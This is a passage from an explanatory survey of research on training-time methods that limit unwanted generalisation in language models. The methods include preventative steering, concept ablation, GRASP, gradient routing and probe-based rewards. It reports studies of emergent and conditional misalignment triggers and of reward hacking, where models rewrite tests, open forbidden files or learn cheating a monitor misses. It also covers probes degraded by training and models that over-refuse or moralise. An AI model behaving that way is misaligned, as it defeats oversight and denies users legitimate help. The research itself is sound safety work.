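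Reinforcement learning was a clear exception. Kaczér and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to solve maths problems and averaged the results of three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7% |
| With the evil vector at strength 1 | 66.0% |
| With the evil vector at strength 5 | 38.3% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.0% |

The weaker vector cancelled the entire gain, and the stronger one left the model much worse than before. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from answers it generates during training, which the vector also distorts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses existing answers. However, an inoculation prompt also affects the generated answers, and it did no harm here. The experiment used only one small model and one task. But reinforcement learning is an important part of how companies train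 their strongest models, so preventative steering's good results in ordinary fine-tuning may not carry over to those models.

### What an audit of refusals found

These tests measure the target trait, general knowledge and the ability to learn. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues published an audit of whether models trained with preventative steering still refuse harmful requests, which earlier evaluations had left out. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on hallucinated or sycophantic answers, adding the corresponding vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3.

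Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so neither measure revealed a problem. The table shows the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, without the vector and with it at a strength of 3.

| Model | Attack success, hallucination vector | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Attack success, sycophancy vector |
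|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3 | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0 | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals happened at strengths of 1.25 or less, where hallucination scores were still above 96 on every model. A developer seeing those scores might have concluded that the edit was too weak to matter. On Llama, the effect on refusals also partly reversed, with attack success falling to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25 before rising again.

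The changes were smaller with the sycophancy vector, and they differed enough between tests that relying on any one test would have been misleading. On the largest model, attack success did not change on HarmBench and fell slightly on a second set of attacks, but compliance with unsafe requests from a third test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose while compliance on XSTest fell.

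Tang and colleagues point out that the large improvement with the hallucination vector may come mainly from preventing a second bad effect of the training data. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have damaged the model's refusals. Without any vector, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after training on hallucinated answers, but only 8% after training on sycophantic ones.

Adding the hallucination vector while training on harmless data would help separate the two explanations. If refusals still changed, the damaged baseline could not be the reason. The researchers could also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses more of everything would look safer on these tests but be less useful.

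Each result comes from a single training run, so there is no estimate of the variation between runs. The drops of 39 to 85 points on all three models are too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the small sycophancy effects could be. The audit shows that good scores on general knowledge and coherence are poor indicators of whether refusals have changed.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

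Even a refusal test can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They studied three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They did not test preventative steering, and none of the three methods edits the model's representations directly.

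For the first method, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. Mixing in ordinary conversations seemed to keep misalignment low when there was no coding prompt. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. The next table gives the rates with the coding prompt.

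| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Diluting the bad data had mainly taught the models when to misbehave. They still misbehaved broadly, giving harmful advice and expressing extreme views on topics unrelated to code. A more everyday trigger had a similar effect in a model trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

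Training on harmless data afterwards was more effective than mixing it in. A version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, but much lower than with mixing.

After inoculation, a prompt that seems harmless can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt, and even a prompt telling it to be truthful caused misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought back the behaviour it was supposed to suppress.

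These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on answers written by a different model. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they usually would in reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, using its own answers reduced misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6% under the original inoculation prompt and eliminated it under the similar and opposite prompts.

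### Whether preventative steering hides misbehaviour too

Preventative steering might create fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, because users can type something that resembles an inoculation prompt but cannot add a vector to the activations. However, a prompt can still move the activations in a similar direction, and a model can also link the trait to other features of its training data, as it did with the fish recipes.

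Grant and colleagues found some evidence of such a link. They first trained and tested all their models with the same short system prompt. When they retested them with Qwen's default system prompt, the evil score of the model trained with preventative steering fell from 33.3 to 4.8. With inoculation it fell from 31.6 to 1.2, while the score after plain training fell by only 6.7 points. The evil that remained after preventative steering was largely tied to the training context, so a developer who tested only with the default prompt would have missed most of it.

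This is a milder form of conditional misalignment. Even in the training context, the protected model was much less evil than the unprotected one. At a strength of 9, it scored only 2.8 in that context, which leaves little evil behavior for a trigger to bring back, although that strength also blocked most of the harmless learning. However, Grant and colleagues changed only the system prompt and did not search for triggers among prompts that resemble the training examples.

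Riché and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They trained models on data with a wanted and an unwanted trait, then tried to bring back the unwanted one with system prompts that did not ask for it. Some of these prompts negated the inoculation prompt, some copied its structure, and others shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. In models trained with inoculation prompting, some prompts of each kind strongly triggered the unwanted trait. The researchers included preventative steering in a larger version of the test and describe the overall conclusions as similar, but they discuss those results only for inoculation prompting and their own method, inoculation adapters.

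An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers first train to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns from the mixed data and then discard it. A user cannot supply an adapter or a steering vector in a prompt. The basic version of the adapter left no new triggers in the main tests, which supports the idea that removing the source of the trait from the model is safer than removing a prompt. But a variant that learned when to apply the adapter left visible triggers, even though the researchers discarded that adapter too. Preventative steering therefore needs its own test. For example, researchers could train a model on insecure code while adding the evil vector, then ask it general questions with the coding prompt.

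## Removing a concept during fine-tuning and choosing which layers learn

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted concept's direction during fine-tuning, whereas preventative steering adds it, so with CAFT the model has to learn its task without the concept. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed CAFT in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* for cases where better training data can't solve the problem. For example, a model might behave well in every test and badly only after deployment, leaving the developer with no bad behaviour to correct.

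### Training without a concept

CAFT works as follows:

1. Find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model normally and apply principal component analysis to the changes in its activations. This picks out the few directions that account for most of the change. Another way is to use a sparse autoencoder.
2. Read the texts on which each direction has its most extreme readings, and select the directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts. A language model can do some of this work, but not as well as people.
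3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, ablating the selected directions throughout.
4. Run the finished model without any edit.

Ablation during training removes the concept's direction v from both the activations and the gradient. As training works backwards from the loss, the same formula that changes the activations turns the gradient g into g − (g·v)v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example, a gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), whose dot product with v is zero. The earlier layers therefore get no signal to write more of the concept at that point, and the later layers have none of it to use there.

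kh4dien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Writing insecure code was the skill to keep, and the broader misbehaviour was what they wanted to prevent. Some of the directions they selected were active on texts about illegal activities, violence or secrets. Ablating principal components cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models still learned to write insecure code. Sparse autoencoder directions were less effective.

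CAFT did more than weaken the training. Models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Ablating random directions, or just the top-ranked ones, also reduced misalignment less than ablating the directions the researchers selected.

The other tasks were multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in every training example also matched a profession's gender stereotype. In another, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to learn to ignore one. The test questions reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would nearly always be wrong. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Sparse autoencoder directions worked better than principal components on these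 tasks.

CAFT failed when the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from a question about pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding separate directions for these closely related concepts. They also warn that the model might represent an ablated concept partly along other directions, and so learn to use it anyway. Even a perfect ablation rules out only one of the lessons a model could draw from its training data, so the model might still learn another unwanted one.

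CAFT's results on emergent misalignment come from only two models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which studies a much wider range of models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, points out that nobody has tested whether CAFT works across that range. Each new model would need its own interpretation work, although the version of CAFT that uses principal components avoids training a sparse autoencoder.

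### Why removing and adding can both work

Removing a trait's direction during training can prevent the trait, and so can adding it. Anthropic's original paper on persona vectors suggested an explanation of this puzzling result for evil and sycophancy. Ablation sets a reading to zero, which may not be its neutral value. Suppose the original model's reading for evil on ordinary text is −2. Setting it to 0 raises it by 2, just as preventative steering at a strength of 2 would. In such cases, CAFT would be a form of preventative steering.

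In an online discussion of the two methods, CAFT's developers replied that this could be only part of the answer, because ablation also blocks the gradient. They tested the two effects separately on the models from their original experiments:

- **Changing only the activations.** They subtracted the concept from the activations but let the gradient through. In one model this worked almost as well as full CAFT, while in the other it didn't reduce misalignment at all.
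- **Blocking only the gradient.** In the model where changing the activations had failed, this recovered most of CAFT's effect.

CAFT therefore seems to work partly for different reasons in different models, and its developers don't know what determines which effect dominates. Ablating the same directions in the original models, without any training, could test the preventative-steering explanation. If that explanation is right, ablation should make the original model more misaligned in the case where changing the activations was enough.

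Knowing which effect is responsible would help a developer choose a direction. Blocking the gradient helps only if the developer has found the directions that training would use, whereas adding a vector could work with any direction that produces the unwanted behaviour, because training then puts less pressure on the model to learn that behaviour by any route.

This may also explain an apparent conflict with Grant and colleagues, who found that a model still became almost as evil when they removed the gradient's component along the evil direction. They computed that direction from the original model's activations on evil and harmless answers, whereas CAFT's principal components come from changes fine-tuning had already made to a copy of the model. Their training data also taught evil directly rather than indirectly, as insecure code does.

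### Blocking only the gradient

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that ablating activations removes too much, since the original model may have legitimate uses for the concept. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the concept:

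1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change to each weight matrix.
2. Find the largest single component of each change. It consists of a direction v that the matrix reads from its input and a direction u that it writes to its output.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the original. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ, which removes the part along that component.

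GRASP assumes that the largest component is the unwanted trait, so nobody has to interpret or label the directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption is plausible for insecure code, because every example shares the same malicious intent, while the coding skill is spread over many kinds of security hole.

They prove a minimum for how well the component matches the trait. With enough training data, the minimum is approximately

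match ≥ 1 − 2/(s√r)

where a match of 1 is perfect, s is how many times stronger the trait's average gradient is than the task's, and r is the number of equally strong parts that make up the task. If s is 10 and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the trait and the task are equally strong, the minimum falls to 0.6, and if the task also has only one part, the formula guarantees nothing. In that case GRASP might remove the skill instead of the trait.

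The table shows results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Misalignment is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers. Skill is the percentage of code completions with a security hole. The original model scored 39.9% on skill. The "labelled direction" comes from comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

| Training | Misalignment | Skill |
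|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient blocked along labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient blocked along labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP eliminated misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. With the labelled direction, most of the misalignment returned on the second pass, apparently because the model learned the trait along other directions. The comparison with CAFT is less certain because the CAFT figures appear to come from its developers' own experiments. An 18-fold reduction to 0.5% implies that about 9% misalignment followed plain fine-tuning in those experiments, not 4%.

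GRASP also helped with data that was not written to be harmful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned right politically. Plain fine-tuning made right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics 13.7 percentage points more likely. The increase was 6.1 points with GRASP and 12.3 points with activation ablation during training, which used directions found in the same way. The model's financial advice got worse under both plain fine-tuning and GRASP, with its quality falling from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 and 0.99 respectively.

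### Estimating how far a behaviour will spread

These methods try to stop a behaviour from spreading, but a developer may also want to estimate how far it will spread. The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between a behaviour's rates inside and outside the training domain makes such estimates possible. It appears after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage to the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The relation is

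probit(rate in the new domain) = α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour increases in the new domain as the model learns it in the training domain. The next table shows the formula's output for two values of β, with an invented α of −1.

| Unsafe answers in training domain | In new domain, β = 0.6 | In new domain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 8% |
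| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 34% | 27% |
| 98% | 58% | 42% |

A developer who has fitted the line for a pair of domains can measure a new model's behaviour in the training domain and estimate its behaviour in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the line to the other four, and predicting the missing model's rates. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the missing model's own average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe behaviour. For unsafe behaviour, R² was below zero in 7 of the 50 tests.

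The gap between the R² values of 0.67 and 0.94 probably exaggerates the difference in accuracy. Converted back to percentages, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. R² compares the errors with how much the rates vary, so it can be low when the rates barely vary, even if the predictions are close. The lowest R², −6.81, came from a model whose rates of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, and the typical error there was 14 points.

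With an error of 10 points, the method can distinguish a behaviour that spreads widely from one that hardly spreads, but it can't rule out a rare, dangerous behaviour. It also needs earlier measurements in both domains, so it can't predict problems in a setting nobody has thought to test.

### Training only the late layers

The common ways of restraining training mostly leave the slope unchanged, so Mukherjee and colleagues also tried training only three consecutive layers at a time, with the rest fixed. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains when they combined the models, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

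A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the line's intercept α can also change. The researchers therefore compared early-layer and late-layer models whose rates of unsafe answers in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, late-layer training lowered the rate in the new domain by a median of only 2 points. But when both models had learned the behaviour thoroughly, giving unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points, and the late-layer model had the lower rate in 94% of comparisons. About three quarters of the comparisons used one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

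Training only the late layers probably lowers the slope less relative to ordinary fine-tuning than relative to training only the early layers, because ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers. In one case, the slope was 1.15 for the early layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the late layers. Still, on Qwen2.5-14B, switching from the whole model to the late layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28, a larger change than any of the tested common methods of restraining training produced.

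Whichever layers were trained, sycophancy was about as common in each new domain as in the training domain, so choosing the layers gave no control over the spread. A developer would have to check whether the method works for each trait.

Training later layers may also limit useful generalisation. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a skill that a developer would want to spread to other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave a lower slope when they tested the model on these.

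The best layer for steering doesn't show which layers to train. Qwen2.5-14B became most unsafe when steered at the middle layers, and the slope didn't change consistently with the depth of the steered layer. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why training and steering differ in this way.

### Choosing where a concept is stored

A developer can also decide before training where the model will store a concept, instead of searching for its direction afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by masking gradients so that each piece of training data can change only a chosen part of the network. If all the data about one subject changes the same part, deleting that part should remove what the model learned about the subject.

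*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could update only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads, which the researchers set to zero after training. For the same performance on other subjects, this removed more biology than leaving the articles out of the training data, but it used about 6% more computing power. The advantage may come from how the method handles labelling errors. In a smaller experiment, examples that were missing a label still mostly changed the reserved part, whereas filtering would let them train the whole model.

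*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each of several sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module was about as effective as never training on the subject. The developer can also keep the module for trusted users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in its production models and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

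These experiments removed knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, a behaviour in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its solution. An automatic monitor detected only the crudest kind of cheating.

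The GRAFT method adds two sets of neurons to every layer. Answers that the monitor flags can change only one set, which the researchers delete after training. Other answers change both sets. The finished model cheated on 1.6% of puzzles, compared with 4.7% before this training, and its rate of correct solutions rose from 60% to 79%. Without this routing, a model with the same extra neurons still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion. When the researchers instead used the monitor to penalise flagged answers, the model stopped the crude cheating but learned a kind that the monitor couldn't detect, and used it on about 26% of puzzles.

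The model trained with GRAFT also cheated less and solved more puzzles than the one trained with preventative steering. On a separate set of programming problems, the model trained with preventative steering solved 36%, down from 61% before training. This adds to the earlier evidence that preventative steering can interfere with reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

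Because training on ordinary answers changes both sets of neurons, some of the useful skill may end up in the set the researchers delete. GRAFT also can't teach a skill that the model never practises. In one small experiment, the model tried to cheat on every prompt, so it produced no honest answers for training to reinforce.

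## Using readings of the model's internals as a training reward

GRAFT depends on a monitor that detects at least some of the bad answers. A probe can do this for properties that are hard to check from the text alone, such as whether a claim is true. Developers can also train the model directly on the probe's readings, but they need to know whether the probe still works after training.

Developers can add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe. Backpropagation traces every calculation that contributed to the loss and finds how to change each weight to reduce it. Because the probe is one of those calculations, training can lower a text's score without changing the text. Alternatively, developers can use the score to help decide which answers the model should give more often, without backpropagating through the probe. The score can be part of the reward in reinforcement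 learning, or it can determine which of two answers training makes more likely.

### Why a policy gradient does not pass through the probe

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients. The model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y and R(y) = r(y) − λs(y) for its reward, which is the ordinary reward minus the probe penalty. The average reward is

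J = Σ π(y)R(y)

Training moves the weights along the gradient of J. If the rewards are fixed numbers, only π(y) depends on the weights, so

∇J = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = average of R(y)∇log π(y)

where the average is over answers that the model writes. The probe's score only affects how strongly training pushes each answer up or down. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derive the term that this leaves out. If the probe reads the model being trained, s also depends on the weights, and the full gradient includes

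−λ × average of ∇s(y)

This is the only term that passes through the probe. An ordinary policy gradient omits it, and it is zero if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. Both solve the task and earn 1, the probe scores them 0.8 and 0.2, and λ is 1. The reward is then 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the average is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. With fixed scores, training can raise this average only by making the model give answer B more often. With backpropagation, training can also lower A's probe score while the model keeps giving answer A.

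Indirect pressure remains even without that term, because training favours any text that the probe scores well, including text that it misjudges. The activations also change whenever the weights do, so if the probe reads the model being trained, its scores may improve even when the text doesn't. Reading a frozen copy instead prevents this, because the score then depends only on the text, but training can still favour text that the probe misjudges.

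Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, saw this kind of pressure when they trained a model to write coding tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. A probe on a frozen copy predicted the difficulty, and its prediction supplied the reward. The share of suitable tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for the smaller of two target models, but the tasks converged on one topic. Using the lowest score from several probes reduced this convergence and kept most of the gain.

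### Rewarding a model for correcting made-up claims

Prasad and colleagues used probe rewards to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B. They chose this task because checking a long answer properly requires a web search for each claim. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, finds the factual claims in a sample of answers and labels each as supported or made up.
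2. Two probes learn from these labels. One finds claims in the text, and the other estimates whether each claim is made up.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate conversation.
4. Two further probes, which also learned from Gemini's labels, score the retractions and corrections. They read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text.
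5. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. Reinforcement learning then updates the model for 360 steps.

The trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original when it ran with the probing system and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 points came from resolving false claims after a probe flagged them. The other 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

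Without any training, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it used the same probing system and inserted its own corrections, so roughly half of the reported reduction doesn't depend on the probe rewards. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the improvement. Most benchmark scores barely changed. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

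Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had damaged the reward probes by using them to choose the best of 32 corrections, reading either the original model or the trained one. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often, so the probes still ranked corrections well on the trained model. The researchers tested only one training run and say longer training might give a different result. The same grader labelled the data and measured the final hallucination rate, although the researchers checked its labels by hand.

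### The same goal with and without backpropagation

Fel and colleagues compared the two uses of a probe more directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of the probe penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the models solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

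A developer who measured only cheating would have had no reason to prefer one version over another, but the versions affected the original probe differently. Its accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% with backpropagation (guessing would give 50%), but was still 87 to 90% when the score served only as a reward. A new probe trained on the finished model reached 97 to 98% in every case.

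The aim of a second experiment was to stop Mistral-7B from complying with harmful requests. The table gives the model's average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original probe's AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a harmful answer above a safe one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
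| None | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Backpropagation through the probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |

The reward reduced harmfulness more than the backpropagation method and preserved the probe better, but the model refused more safe requests. With much longer training, the model gave long moralising answers or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. The two methods in the table used different kinds of probe. But when Fel and colleagues used the backpropagation method's probe as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, so the difference in how well the probe was preserved came from backpropagation, not the kind of probe. These results are from one training run per setting.

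The backpropagation method comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026). The method reduced harmfulness substantially only when the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to those on the original models. The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

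Although Libon and colleagues' models became less harmful, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers were disrupted text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content, but the objective didn't specify what a good answer would look like.

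### Reducing toxicity with preferences or a penalty

An earlier study also found that the training method affects the probes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training, to reply to toxic online comments without being toxic itself. They compared two methods:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making one more likely relative to the other. For each comment, the model wrote five replies, and a probe chose the least toxic as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. No gradient passed through the probe.
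- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to predict toxic comments, with the probe's score as a penalty in the loss. The gradient passed through the probe.

Wehner and Fritz also ran DPO using an ordinary text classifier to choose the preference pairs. The table shows how well probes detected toxicity after DPO. The held-back probes came from the original model and were not used in training.

| DPO pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-back probes | AUROC, new probes |
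|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Choosing pairs with a probe reduced this rate slightly less than choosing them with the classifier, but kept the probes much more accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to prefer answers according to a probe helps preserve the features that the probe reads.

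Supervised fine-tuning showed no such advantage. The penalty lowered the toxicity rate only from 38% to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning without the penalty, and new probes still reached 0.97. The probes were still accurate, but such a weak penalty did not test them severely.

The study used a single training run per method and only 100 test comments, so one reply changes the toxicity rate by one percentage point. The damage from the text classifier may be specific to this setting. When Fel and colleagues used a text-based judge to choose DPO pairs for harmlessness, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 to 0.87.

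### Probes go stale anyway

A probe can become unreliable even if nobody trains against it, because representations also shift during ordinary reinforcement learning. This does not always ruin the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for deciding whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. The model could get the reward by answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and in some runs it learned to give that answer almost every time. On the version of the task with shorter proofs, a probe built before training could still use such a model's activations to identify which conclusions really followed from the rules.

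Fine-tuning can do more damage to probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for harmful requests, private information and two other properties on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information failed most often, and probes for refusal seldom failed. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without new labelled examples.

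The drift varies widely between settings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes falling to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites work in which probes from pretrained models often still worked on the instruction-tuned versions. A probe kept out of training can therefore still lose accuracy, so developers need to retest it after any substantial update. They also need a comparison run without the probe reward to measure how much damage the reward causes.

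### Whether developers should train on internals at all

Some AI safety researchers and commentators think developers should not use probes in training. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularised the objection in March 2025 under the name "the most forbidden technique". Critics argue that developers can no longer use a tool as an independent check once they have used it in training. Suppose a lie detector flags 40% of a model's answers before training and 5% afterwards. The drop is evidence that the model lies less if nobody trained against the detector. But if training was designed to lower the detector's readings, they would probably fall whether or not the model became more honest. Several research groups have found that training against a detector can make a model harder to read instead of more honest.

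Few critics object to every use of these readings in training. Many would accept training a model to score well on one measure of good behaviour if developers judged the result by a different measure and kept that measure, and anything closely resembling it, out of training. Their main worry is that companies will adopt these methods for their strongest models before anyone has shown that such a check still works after such training.

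Defenders reply that all training optimises an imperfect measure, and that a model's internals offer many checks. If one probe fails, a probe trained on other data or an activation oracle might still work. They consider some uses reasonable if the score serves only as a reward, preferably from a frozen copy, and if developers test the finished model with different kinds of checks that they did not use in training. It also helps if the desired behaviour is easy to learn, as Prasad and colleagues believe correcting false claims was. Libon and colleagues agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that researchers need to run more experiments on the benefits and risks.

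Supporters of this research disagree about whether to update the probe during training. Libon and colleagues' results favour updating it, but others fear that repeated updates would eventually make the concept unreadable to any similar probe. Fel and colleagues say it is unclear whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models and longer training. Fel, Prasad and their colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, so replications by others would be especially useful.

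The central disagreement is about whether different checks fail together. New probes usually worked in these experiments, which supports the defenders, but training a new probe requires labelled examples. Researchers can label toxic replies by reading them and cheating by checking which files the model opened, but they can't label a lie that nobody has detected, and an independent check would matter most for those lies. Libon and colleagues trained their honesty probes on models that had been instructed to deceive, and a model that deceives for its own reasons may represent deception differently.

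## Whether edited models keep coherent beliefs

Most edits described so far target traits or behaviours, but developers can also change what a model treats as true. They might do this to replace an outdated fact, or to make a model act during a safety test as if it were in ordinary use. Such an edit can leave the model's answers inconsistent, as with the customer-service model that placed one head office in two cities.

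### What coherence requires

Coherent beliefs meet three conditions:

- They are logically consistent.
- Their strengths obey the laws of probability. Philosophers call the strength of a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 should have a credence of 0.3 in no rain.
- They change in line with evidence. On the Bayesian view, evidence should strengthen a belief if it was more likely to appear with the belief true than with the belief false.

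To check the second condition in a language model, researchers need a way to measure its credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether a claim is true and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 60%, "no" has 20% and evasive replies have the remaining 20%, the credence is 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75. The full version counts every way of agreeing or disagreeing. The measure covers only what the model would say, so it doesn't work for a model that lies.

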